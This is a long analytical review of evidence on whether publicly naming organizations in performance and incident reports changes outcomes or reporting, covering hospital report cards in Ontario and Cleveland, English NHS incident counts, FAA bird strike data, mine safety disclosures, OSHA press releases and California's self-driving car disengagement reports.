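Ontario gave hospitals confidential reports on their bypass surgery results for several years before making the reports public. *Public versus private institutional performance reporting*, by Guru, Fremes and colleagues, covers 67,693 patients who had the operation between 1991 and 2002. The adjusted death rate was 29 percent lower in the years of confidential reports than in the years before any reports, and it did not fall further once the reports became public. During the confidential period, deaths in the hospital also fell faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada.

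This is good evidence that feedback can work without publicity. It is weaker evidence that publicity adds nothing, because the hospitals may have made the easiest improvements before the public saw their results.

In a later trial in Ontario, researchers chose at random which hospitals to name first, which the Wisconsin researchers could not do. Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, assigned 86 hospital organizations to have their results published in either January 2004 or September 2005. The report cards showed how often patients with heart attacks or heart failure received recommended care, such as aspirin within six hours of arrival, but did not include deaths. Nurses employed by the researchers collected the data to prevent hospitals from gaming it. News coverage of the first release reached an estimated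 12 million people.

Of the hospitals named first, 73 percent said they had started at least one project to improve heart attack care in response, compared with 47 percent of the others, which had only seen the first group's results. But the share of recommended heart attack care that patients received rose just 1.5 percentage points more in the first group (95 percent confidence interval −2.2 to 5.1). For heart failure, the difference was 0.6 points (−4.5 to 5.7). The counts of improvement activities in Wisconsin are therefore weaker evidence of better care, since hospitals can start many projects without a measurable change in care.

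Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell from 11.7 to 9.8 percent in the first group and stayed at 12.2 percent in the second. The adjusted difference was 2.5 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 4.9 and this was one of several secondary outcomes. Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local changes may have added up to fewer deaths. They may be right, but recorded care changed so little that chance is a serious alternative explanation. Because the trial compared public reports with no reports, even a clear benefit would not have shown that publicity works better than private feedback.

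### Cleveland's hospital reports

Cleveland had tried a larger report card. Employers, hospitals and doctors set up Cleveland Health Quality Choice, which began releasing results in 1993. It published two reports a year, according to *Published reports of in-hospital deaths for certain conditions*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's health research agency. The program's director said deaths from six major conditions had fallen by 30 percent at 27 hospitals.

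Baker and colleagues (2002) counted deaths both in the hospital and after discharge among 91,539 Medicare patients with six conditions from 1991 to 1997. Among heart attack patients, the adjusted death rate in the hospital fell by 4.1 percentage points, but the rate between discharge and 30 days after admission rose by 3.0 points. Their overall death rate within 30 days of admission did not fall significantly. That 30-day rate fell by about 1.5 points each for heart failure and chronic lung disease, but rose by 4.3 points for stroke.

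The average stay had become almost 30 percent shorter, which by itself means more patients die after discharge, so hospitals' figures could have improved without their sending dying patients home for that purpose. The Cleveland Clinic and its affiliated hospitals withdrew while the program was preparing to publish deaths within 30 days, according to *Cleveland Clinic, related hospitals pull out of report-card project*. John Clough, a senior executive at the clinic, said that nobody used the reports.

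Clough and colleagues (2002) compared Cleveland with the rest of Ohio. Deaths in the hospital fell by 0.21 percentage points every six months in Cleveland and 0.18 points elsewhere, which was not a significant difference, according to a research review by Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*. Clough was not neutral, and his side later published a letter titled *Cleveland Health Quality Choice was a failure, not a martyr*. But his study found no clear advantage for Cleveland even though it used deaths in the hospital, the measure that made Cleveland's improvement look largest.

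Hospitals with bad results did not respond much either. In *The effect of publicly reporting hospital performance on market share* (2003), Baker and colleagues found that the five hospitals with the highest death rates lost an average of 0.6 percentage points of market share, which could easily have been due to chance. The 30-day death rate fell by 0.4 percentage points at the worst hospitals and 0.5 at average ones. However, one hospital went from consistently more deaths than expected to consistently fewer soon after the program first identified it as an outlier.

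Baker's team suggested that consumers were not interested or found the reports hard to interpret, that businesses were unwilling to reward good hospitals, and that hospitals did not know how to improve. Hibbard and colleagues likewise credit the Wisconsin results partly to a report that was easy to understand and reached many homes. Having a specific problem to work on may have mattered as much. Wisconsin hospitals blamed their poor childbirth ratings largely on bleeding after delivery, whereas a hospital with a high death rate from pneumonia or stroke has less idea what to fix.

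### Reviews of the research

Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, reviewed 27 studies. Fourteen found a benefit, nine found no significant effect, three had mixed results and one found harm. The reviewers pooled the ten studies with enough data on deaths and estimated that patients were 15 percent less likely to die with public reporting than without it (relative risk 0.85, 95 percent confidence interval 0.79 to 0.92).

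The confidence interval makes this estimate look more certain than it is. The studies' I², the share of the variation in their results that chance does not explain, was 99.1 percent. When results differ this much, their average is a poor guide to what a new report card would do. The review classed six of the ten studies as comparing the same hospitals at different times, and these gave a relative risk of 0.85. The other four, which compared different hospitals over the same period, gave 0.91. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if general medical progress inflated the apparent benefit of publication in the before-and-after studies. Campanella and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rate the evidence as low quality.

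Some of the studies also provide little evidence about the effect of publication. The review counts Guru's Ontario study as positive, although deaths there stopped falling when the results became public. It also counts Jha and Epstein's New York study as positive, although that study showed that the ratings were informative, not that publishing them improved care. One of the ten pooled studies evaluated a program that paid hospitals for good performance. Another compared deaths after angioplasty in New York, which published them, and Michigan, which did not. The raw death rate was 0.83 percent in New York and 1.54 percent in Michigan, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for patients' other illnesses. Neither the Wisconsin experiment nor Tu's randomized trial is among the 27 studies.

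Prang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies published between 2000 and 2020, including Tu's trial but not the Wisconsin experiment. They thought the studies were too different to pool. They rated the evidence that publication improves clinical outcomes "moderate", which by their definition means only that more than half of the studies found a significant benefit, whatever its size.

The largest study in their review, *Public reporting of mortality rates for hospitalized Medicare patients* (2016), is less encouraging. Joynt and colleagues used data on 20.7 million patients to study Hospital Compare, a US government website that at first published only how often hospitals gave recommended care. In 2008 it added death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. These rates had been falling by 0.23 percentage points a quarter, and afterwards they fell by 0.09 points a quarter. Publication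 may not have caused the slowdown, since further improvement may have become harder. But if publishing death rates had cut deaths by anything like 15 percent, a study this large should have detected it.

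## Incident counts published by name: English hospitals and American bird strikes

Unlike the data that nurses collected for Ontario's report cards, an incident count depends on which reports an organization's own staff choose to file. Staff might file fewer once outsiders can see the organization's name beside the total. English hospitals and American airports and airlines all went through this change in the spring of 2009, and reports kept coming in in both countries.

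### English hospitals, trust by trust

The National Patient Safety Agency, an NHS body, had been collecting incident reports in a national database since 2003. An incident was any event during a patient's care that harmed or could have harmed the patient. Staff reporting an incident chose its type and the degree of harm from menus, then described what had happened.

In March 2009 the agency began publishing figures for every NHS trust and local health board in England and Wales. The figures covered the number, type and severity of incidents staff had reported over six months, but not the details of individual cases, according to Digital Health's *Trust incident reports published* (2009). The head of Monitor, a hospital regulator, said boards could now compare their hospitals' reporting with that of others.

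The agency believed that a trust with a high reporting rate was far more likely to have high safety standards, HSJ reported, so it did not want readers to treat a high figure as a bad mark. About two-thirds of the incidents had harmed nobody, which HSJ took as a sign that staff were reporting mistakes they could have hidden. Leicester City, a trust responsible for local health services, had almost nine times the average for trusts of its kind. It employed two people to persuade clinicians to report incidents, and this is a likelier explanation for its high figure than nine times as many mishaps.

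Trusts also had some reason to want their published counts to go up, because a low count could be embarrassing. Within days of the first release, the Healthcare Commission, which inspected the NHS, said many trusts were not reporting enough, according to Digital Health's *Report shows flaws in safety reporting* (2009).

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, found that acute hospitals filed 66,931 incident reports between 2003 and 2005 and were filing 1,093,091 a year by 2013. But the early total is low partly because hospitals were still joining the system, and reporting was growing well before anyone published trusts' names. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, found that reporting rates rose steadily in the 18 months after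 each hospital connected to the database.

These totals rule out a lasting collapse in reporting after 2009, but they cannot show whether publication sped up or slowed the growth. Determining that would require yearly or monthly figures from before and after March 2009, and preferably a comparison with a country that kept its hospitals' counts private.

### What a high reporting rate means

The agency's advice to readers was partly right. Hutchinson's team found that hospitals with higher reporting rates did better in staff surveys on safety culture and got better risk-management ratings from the NHS body that handles negligence claims. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of these hospitals' reports, which suggests that their staff were also reporting problems that are easier to overlook than a fall. However, reporting rates had no apparent link to death rates, hospital size or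 patients' length of stay.

Howell and colleagues repeated the exercise with data for 2011, when the typical trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The table shows how closely a trust's reporting rate correlated with other facts about it. A correlation of 1 means that trusts rank in the same order on both measures, −1 means that they rank in the opposite order, and zero means no relationship.

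| | Correlation with reporting rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say it tells them about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
| Staff say they hear what changed as a result | 0.20 | Yes |
| Staff say it treats reports confidentially | 0.17 | Yes |
| Staff say it punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |
| Patients' overall rating of their care | 0.09 | No |
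| Deaths relative to expected deaths | −0.01 | No |
| Negligence claims per bed | −0.15 | No |
| Number of beds | −0.07 | No |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.26, is weak and accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in trusts' ranks. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because filing many reports may itself lead staff to hear more about incidents.

The confidentiality result is better evidence for protecting the people who file reports than for hiding their employers' names. Staff in the survey answered questions about how their own trust treated reports, and a nurse can believe that an employer will keep a report confidential even though the trust's total number of reports is public.

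Howell's team also wrote in its summary that hospitals with more reports had fewer negligence claims, but its results do not support this. The correlation could easily be due to chance, and it was even weaker after the researchers accounted for staffing and other factors. The team did find that trusts with more claims per bed had more reports of incidents that caused harm. Harm leads to both claims and reports, so one would expect this if harm reports partly reflect actual harm. Staff may also be more careful to report an injury when they think the patient might sue.

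The lack of any link with deaths is only weak evidence against the idea that hospitals with high reporting rates are safer, because most incidents are minor and hospital death ratios are only weakly related to the number of avoidable deaths. A trust's reporting rate also depends on which services it runs. Maternity staff and pharmacies were especially likely to report incidents that harmed nobody. For pharmacies, this may be because pharmacists routinely check prescriptions for errors.

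The larger problem is that few harmful incidents reached the database. Howell's team cites a 2007 study that searched patients' notes in an NHS hospital and found that the system had captured only 5 percent of the incidents that harmed someone. With so many incidents unreported, a hospital's count could easily rise while its patients were becoming safer. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

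### A league table of openness

In March 2016 the government ranked hospitals on their openness about mistakes instead of the number they reported. The ranking drew on the reporting database and the 2015 NHS staff survey. Trusts scored well if staff thought error-reporting procedures were fair and effective, felt secure raising concerns about unsafe care, and felt able to contribute to improvements. The Department of Health's *Learning from mistakes league* (2016) rated 18 of the 230 organizations as outstanding, 102 as good, 78 as giving cause for significant concern, and 32 as having a poor reporting culture.

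The table reverses the usual incentive, because a trust that discourages reports can expect to fall in the ranking. The government also announced legal protection for people who give information after a hospital mistake, which addresses the fear of punishment more directly than any ranking could.

But the league did not measure harm, so a trust could rank near the top while giving dangerous care. Managers could also try to improve their trust's rank by encouraging staff to file many trivial reports, and staff who knew their survey answers would help rank their employer had a reason to answer generously.

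Saffron Cordery of NHS Providers, which represents trusts, welcomed the aim but questioned whether a league table added anything. In NHS Providers' *Learning and transparency must remain focus in new healthcare league tables* (2016), she said readers should also consider inspectors' judgments, and that trusts deal with different patients and different risks. She also warned against naming and shaming individual hospitals. NHS Providers had an obvious interest in avoiding bad publicity for its members, but her point about different risks is fair. The top five included a cancer hospital and two mental health trusts, whose staff see quite different incidents from those in a general hospital. These differences matter less for the survey questions, since a mental health nurse and a surgeon can both judge whether their employer treats people fairly after a mistake.

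### The fight over bird strikes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a database of collisions between aircraft and birds or other animals. Pilots, airlines, airport staff and air traffic controllers send in the reports, which were voluntary in 2009. Parts of the database had been public since 1990, according to AviationPros' *FAA Bird Strike Database Will Be Available to Public On Friday* (2009), but the FAA did not reveal who had submitted a report.

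On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese after taking off from New York, lost thrust in both engines and came down in the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. The Associated Press then asked for the bird strike data under the Freedom of Information Act.

In March the FAA proposed to exempt the database from disclosure, giving its reasons in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009). The agency had promised the people who sent in reports that it would not make the reports public. It saw a "serious potential" that they would stop reporting if releasing raw data could unfairly damage their reputations. It also thought comparisons between airports or airlines would be misleading, because some reported much more thoroughly than others. The FAA claimed a direct link between keeping such data secret and receiving it, but offered no example of the number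 of reports falling after disclosure.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, objected to the proposal, according to Scientific American's *Damaging*. Most of the 47 public comments also opposed it, as the FAA acknowledged when it dropped the plan in *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program; National Wildlife Aircraft Hazard Database* (2009). Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood overruled the FAA, saying "Public disclosure is our job," according to Air & Space's *FAA relents, will make bird strike data public*. The database went online on April 24, with a warning that comparisons between airports or airlines might be misleading.

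### Strike reports before and after

The figures below come from the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). The rates cover commercial aircraft at 338 of the larger airports with a federal certificate to serve airlines. A movement is a takeoff or a landing.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported strikes | 7,638 | 9,509 | 9,898 | 10,109 | 22,372 |
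| Reported strikes that caused damage | 527 | 609 | 603 | 547 | 823 |
| Reported strikes per 100,000 movements | 16.63 | 23.58 | 22.81 | 22.74 | 41.29 |
| Damaging strikes per 100,000 movements | 1.13 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.46 |

In 2009, the year the data became public, the reporting rate rose by 42 percent. The rate of strikes that damaged an aircraft, which are harder to ignore, rose by 22 percent, to about its 2000 level. So aircraft may have hit somewhat more birds that year, but much of the increase probably came from people reporting minor strikes they would previously have ignored.

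Publication is unlikely to have caused the increase. FlightGlobal (2009) reported more strike reports in every month from January to June 2009 than in the same month of 2008, including the months before the database opened. The six-month total rose from 2,466 to 3,493. Mike Begier, who coordinated the government's program on wildlife hazards at airports, attributed the increase partly to greater awareness after the Hudson landing. He said he and his colleagues had thought people might stop reporting once the database was public.

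The same publicity could have hidden a deterrent effect. Subtracting FlightGlobal's half-year totals from the FAA's annual ones suggests that reports were up by 42 percent in the first half of 2009 but by only about 16 percent in the second. These figures are rough because the FAA has since added late reports to its totals. The slowdown might mean that interest in the Hudson landing was fading, or that publication had begun to discourage some people from reporting.

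In 2010 and 2011, after attention to the Hudson landing had faded, the reporting rate stayed within 4 percent of its 2009 level and far above its 2008 level. If publication had deterred many people from reporting, the rate should have fallen by then. This is the best evidence in the American data that naming did not deter reporting, though other changes may have helped keep the rate up. The government was spending heavily on wildlife assessments and fencing at airports, and the FAA was making it easier to report online.

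Growth in reports since 2012 is less informative about voluntary reporting, because air traffic staff have had to report every bird strike they learn of since January of that year. But only about 2,000 reports in 2024, or 9 percent, came solely through their system, while the yearly total had grown by about 12,000 since 2011. Populations of many large birds have also increased, but the average weight of the birds in the reports fell by 64 percent between 2000 and 2024, which suggests that people now report many strikes involving small birds that they would previously have ignored.

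### How many strikes go unreported

The FAA had the biologist Richard Dolbeer estimate what share of strikes people report. Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, started with 27 certificated airports that had well-established wildlife management programs. These airports reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 movements between 2004 and 2008. He assumed that they reported every strike and that all other certificated airports had the same true rate.

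The 27 airports handled 20 percent of the movements. Another 214 airports in the same states handled 38 percent and reported 6.50 strikes per 100,000 movements, and 281 airports elsewhere handled 42 percent and reported 7.11. The average for all of them was therefore:

0.20 × 29.23 + 0.38 × 6.50 + 0.42 × 7.11 = 11.3

Dividing 11.3 by 29.23 gives 39 percent as the share of strikes reported. Earlier estimates, mostly from the 1990s, were around 20 percent.

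The second assumption is doubtful. Airports with many birds nearby have more reason to set up a wildlife program, and the 27 airports also had 3.6 times as many damaging strikes per movement as the others in their states. If they did have more strikes, the true share reported was higher than 39 percent.

Dolbeer also checked reporting without relying on this assumption, by comparing the FAA's database with an engine manufacturer's records of birds sucked into engines. The database included 43 percent of those cases from 1990 to 1994 and 83 percent from 2004 to 2008. Engine strikes are more serious than most, so these shares are probably higher than for strikes in general, but they confirm that reporting was improving long before 2009.

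Reporting kept improving afterwards. A later study by Dolbeer estimated that 42 percent of strikes were reported from 2004 to 2008 and 47 percent from 2009 to 2013, according to AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015). The FAA cites an estimate of 91 percent for the later period when only commercial aircraft at certificated airports are counted. These estimates don't isolate the effect of publication, because each covers five years and the later period begins with the Hudson landing.

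Dolbeer's data do support the FAA's other objection, that comparisons would be unfair. A ranking by raw reporting rates would have put many of the airports with the most developed wildlife programs near the bottom. Among the 13 largest airlines, reported strikes ranged from 6.31 to 59.82 per 100,000 movements. Differences in routes and aircraft may explain some of this gap, but an airline could easily have looked several times more dangerous than a rival because its pilots reported more of their strikes.

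### Why hospital leaders expect reports to fall

The best-known evidence for the fear is *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005), a survey of American hospital executives. It interviewed leaders of 203 hospitals in six states in 2002 and 2003, according to HealthDay. Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report serious errors and let the public see some of the information. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential, and Georgia and Texas did not require them.

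*Mandatory Error Reporting Discourages Disclosure of Information*, a news report, describes a survey of hospital executives. Sixty-nine percent thought that a mandatory reporting system open to the public discouraged staff from reporting errors inside the hospital, and 79 percent thought it encouraged lawsuits. Seventy-three percent expected it to have no effect on patient safety or to harm it. More than 90 percent said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report moderate or minor ones.

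*Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* also found that leaders in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than leaders in states with public ones. This comparison comes closer to testing the effect of publication, but it covers only what executives in different states said they would do. Weissman's team did not count the reports that the executives' hospitals filed.

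Executives had reasons to exaggerate the danger, since public reports could bring their hospitals bad press and lawsuits. According to *Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders*, the researchers acknowledged that hospital leaders have institutional biases and that hospitals may come to accept openness as they get used to it. California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems* notes that executives in states with mandatory systems supported public reporting more than those in states without them, which is consistent with hospitals getting used to openness. But such laws may also have been easier to pass in states where hospitals already objected less.

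Federal inspectors found that hospitals did not report most of the harm events they were required to. Without a comparison between public and confidential reporting systems, this finding cannot show that publicity caused the underreporting.

None of these studies measures a fall in reports caused by naming. The reasons to expect one come from surveys and from inference about people's incentives. The English and American counts are evidence against a large fall, but naming posed a fairly mild threat in both settings. The English agency published totals, which are of little use to a patient who wants to sue, and told readers that a high total was a good sign. The FAA published individual strikes, but it removes the names of the people who report them, and few passengers blame an airline for a bird strike. Massachusetts named the hospitals where major errors had occurred, which gives a hospital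 much more reason not to report them.

A direct test would compare monthly reports in a state that switched from confidential to public reporting with those in states that did not switch. Researchers would need to count deaths and minor injuries separately, because executives said they were less willing to report minor injuries. They would also need to review a sample of patients' charts from before and after the switch, because a fall in reports could mean that hospitals had become safer rather than less willing to report.

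## Mines and workplaces named for safety violations

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Condon reports in *Rules Would Require More Environmental Risk Disclosure in Mining* that federal inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the 18 months before the explosion. Anyone could have looked up those citations, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had posted its inspection reports online since 2000.

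Unlike hospital incidents or bird strikes, violations are found by government inspectors, so an employer can't lower the number by reporting less. Inspectors visit every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times a year (Voh, 2023, *Does mandatory ESG disclosure play a role in NGOs' decisions*).

After the explosion, a West Virginia senator added a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mostly about banks. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, must now include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports to investors. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements regarding coal or other mine safety* lists what they must disclose, including flagrant violations, proposed fines and deaths. Owners must also file a special report within days if an inspector issues an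 imminent danger order, which signals an especially serious breach.

### Old records in a more visible place

The records were already public, so the law made it possible to test whether making them more visible has an effect of its own. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file. *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* (Woody) gives the number of registered owners as 151.

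Citations at the registered companies' mines fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. The researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so changes in inspection time should not distort the result much. But labor productivity also fell by 0.9 percent relative to the other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*.

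Christensen's team thinks the filings worked by making investors aware of safety problems. Investors routinely read financial reports, but many may not have known about MSHA's website or may have found its data hard to use. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Funds that specialize in socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly.

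Activists seem a less likely explanation. In a master's thesis, Voh matched 1,125 mines covered by the law with 1,125 similar ones and found no significant increase in how often campaign groups targeted the covered mines. But executives may have changed their behavior before any investor did. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that SEC filings, which now also describe companies' AI risks, carry legal liability for misstatements. That liability gave chief executives who had never opened MSHA's website a reason to read their own company's safety record. The investor data cannot separate this effect from fear of a falling share price.

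The result is also less certain because Congress passed the law about three months after the explosion, and large listed companies may have reacted to the disaster itself more than small private ones did. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at American coal mines got worse under listed ownership, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. Disclosure could still have made listed companies' mines safer, even if they remained more dangerous than they would be under private owners.

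Woody, a lawyer, objects that the law cannot make mining safe while it covers only SEC-registered companies. This gap also allows something like patient selection, because a registered company could improve its record by selling its most dangerous mines to an owner that isn't registered. The mining industry complains that companies have to count citations that MSHA later withdraws, and that investors learn of an imminent danger order long before the company can challenge it at a hearing, according to an article in the National Law Review.

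### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

Mine operators report injuries to MSHA themselves, and many injuries are never reported. UIC Today's *Majority of mining-related injuries and illness in Illinois go unreported* describes a study of this problem in one large coal state. If operators went from reporting 40 of every 100 injuries to reporting 35, recorded injuries would fall by 12.5 percent even if no mine became safer. Christensen and colleagues found a decline of almost exactly that size.

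The best evidence that injuries really fell, rather than going unreported, is that citations, which come from inspectors, fell by nearly as much. The loss of productivity also suggests this, because working more carefully takes time, while leaving an injury off a form does not slow production. Companies also had little to gain from hiding most injuries, because the law requires them to tell investors about deaths but not about lesser injuries.

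This evidence doesn't prove that injuries fell by the full 13 percent. Some operators may have reported fewer injuries to avoid MSHA's attention while also correcting the violations that inspectors were likely to find. Workers' compensation claims could partly test this, because injured miners have a financial reason to file them.

### Press releases about large fines

Outside mining, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 states, and the other states run their own programs. Inspectors visit fewer than 1 percent of workplaces a year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1 percent of inspections led to fines that large. David Michaels, who became head of OSHA later that year, called this policy "regulation by shaming".

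The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. In one early case, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for hazards such as missing guardrails, and the local paper reported the fine the same day.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other employers. An employer fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about the first. If nearby workplaces in the same industry then behave differently in the two cases, publicity is the likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if employers could negotiate their fines down to just below the cutoff, but OSHA had not announced the cutoff publicly, and fines did not cluster below it.

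An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gives the calculation. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 5 kilometers of an employer fined just above the cutoff than near one fined just below it. Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The estimated effect of an actual press release is therefore:

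0.45 / 0.26 = 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations near employers fined just below the cutoff, so this is a 73 percent drop. Without the division by 0.26, the drop is 19 percent, which is the average effect of crossing the cutoff, whether or not OSHA issued a release.

Several checks support the result:

- The fall was about the same in inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, so it does not come from a change in which workplaces had accidents or complaints.
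- Workplaces in other industries did not improve, however close they were.
- When Johnson pretended that the cutoff was at some other amount, the effect disappeared.
- Before 2009, when only two regions used a $40,000 cutoff, neighbors improved in those two regions and not elsewhere.

The improvement was not confined to trivial violations either. Inspectors found fewer of the most hazardous kind and fewer that were willful or repeated.

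### Serious accidents near the named employers

To find out whether workers were also safer, Johnson counted inspections that OSHA opened because an accident had killed a worker or hospitalized at least three. Such accidents are hard to hide, so underreporting should affect this count much less than ordinary injury counts. Over three years, the neighbors of an employer fined just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections, a 47 percent drop. The number of planned inspections hardly changed, so OSHA had not simply become less active in those places.

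The direction of this result is more believable than its size. A fall of 0.13 serious accidents, or 47 percent, implies that the comparison groups averaged about 0.28 each. If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 points, each release would have had to prevent about half an accident (0.13 / 0.26), which is more than the average group had. Serious accidents are rare, so chance probably exaggerated the effect. The study gives good evidence that employers corrected hazards, but weaker evidence about how many injuries this prevented.

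### One press release or 210 inspections

The most quoted figure from the published paper is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) explains where it comes from. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles, and these find about 30 percent fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by up to 48 percent. So:

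311 × 0.30 / 0.48 = 194

The difference from 210 presumably comes from rounding. Johnson's 2017 draft gave the number as 40 or more, but counted only neighbors within 5 kilometers.

This comparison favors press releases because it counts a release's effect on hundreds of neighbors but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected, although inspections may deter neighbors too. Research that Johnson cites found that when environmental inspectors fined one plant, violations fell across the state. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out improvements at neighbors that OSHA never inspected. In any case, OSHA could not replace inspections with press releases, because it has to inspect a workplace to find a violation to publicize.

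Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. The comparison around the cutoff addresses much of this objection, since other influences should be about the same on both sides. He also doubted that the effect would last, but violations were still lower in the third year. His stronger criticism was that the cutoff could let an employer with many small violations escape publicity, while one with a single large fine did not. The Trump administration later dropped the policy, according to Johnson.

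### Why the neighbors improved

The neighbors had not been named and apparently improved to avoid being next. This effect differs from the one in Wisconsin, where hospitals worked on problems that a report had already linked to them. The employers that OSHA did name also seem to have improved, but Johnson had few repeat inspections of the same workplaces and calls that result suggestive.

Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their workers would respond to bad publicity. In counties where unions were relatively common, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at neighboring workplaces. Where unions were less common, it had no significant effect. The results split similarly between states without right-to-work laws and states with them. These laws weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. Johnson argues that workers with bargaining power can use bad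 publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The estimate of 3.9 exceeds the average number of violations in the whole sample, so it is too high to take literally unless workplaces in union areas started with many more violations.

Areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways, and fear of inspectors could produce the same pattern. Employees can trigger an inspection by complaining to OSHA, and they may be more willing to complain if a union supports them. Johnson tested a version of this explanation by checking whether neighboring workplaces mainly corrected the violations described in the press release. They did not, which suggests they weren't just learning what OSHA was looking for. But a manager who fears an inspection would correct other hazards too. Michaels himself thought some employers wanted to avoid an inspection.

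In a talk, Johnson (2022) reported that the press releases had larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers. Like the mine owners' filings, the press releases gave safety information to people who would not have searched a government database for it.

### Employers' own injury logs

OSHA has also tried to publish the work injury logs that many American employers have to keep. A 2016 rule required large workplaces to send their detailed logs to OSHA, which planned to put them online. OSHA withdrew that requirement in 2019, then issued a new one in 2023 for workplaces with at least 100 employees in certain hazardous industries. The agency expected publicity to encourage employers to prevent injuries. Business groups objected that readers would misunderstand the logs and blame employers for accidents that were not their fault.

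The success of the press releases is a poor guide to the effect of publishing injury logs. Employers have to satisfy an inspector to reduce their recorded violations, but they can shorten their logs by pressuring injured workers to keep quiet. To prevent this, the 2016 rule forbade employers to punish workers for reporting injuries. Even if employers obey, the logs would probably be longer where workers feel freer to report, as with English hospitals' incident counts. Unions, which seem to have made OSHA's press releases effective, could therefore make an employer's published log look worse.

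## Self-driving car companies and their published failure reports

Companies that test self-driving cars, like employers that keep injury logs, write the records that outsiders use to judge them. Under rules dating from 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required each company to report every year how many miles its test cars drove autonomously and how often the software failed or a human took over. The DMV called these events disengagements and published the reports by company until it replaced the system in 2026. This is probably the longest-running example of a government publishing AI failures under the developers' names.

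Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. In 2019 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, averaged 13,219 miles and Cruise, a unit of General Motors, averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Zoox averaged about 1,700 miles and Apple 118. Apple had averaged about one mile the year before, and its cars are unlikely to have become a hundred times better in a year. A DMV spokesman said the reports were not meant for comparing companies, but the American public had no other standardized measure.

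### What counted as a disengagement

For cars with a test driver, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered cases where the company detected a failure of the technology or where safe operation required the driver to take immediate control. Whether safety required a takeover is a matter of judgment. A driver who grabs the wheel as the car drifts toward a parked truck can't know whether the car would have corrected itself. If the company later decides that the car would have, it can argue that safety did not require the takeover and leave the incident out of its report.

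In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for dropping the rule, the California DMV described it as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the text of the rule. Suppose test drivers take over 50 times in 100,000 miles, and the company judges that 40 of these takeovers were only precautions. The company would average 2,000 miles per disengagement under the department's description and 10,000 under the text of the rule. According to The Robot Report, Cruise advertised an average of 28,520 miles per "reportable disengagement" for 2020. The word "reportable" suggests that Cruise also had takeovers it did not have to report.

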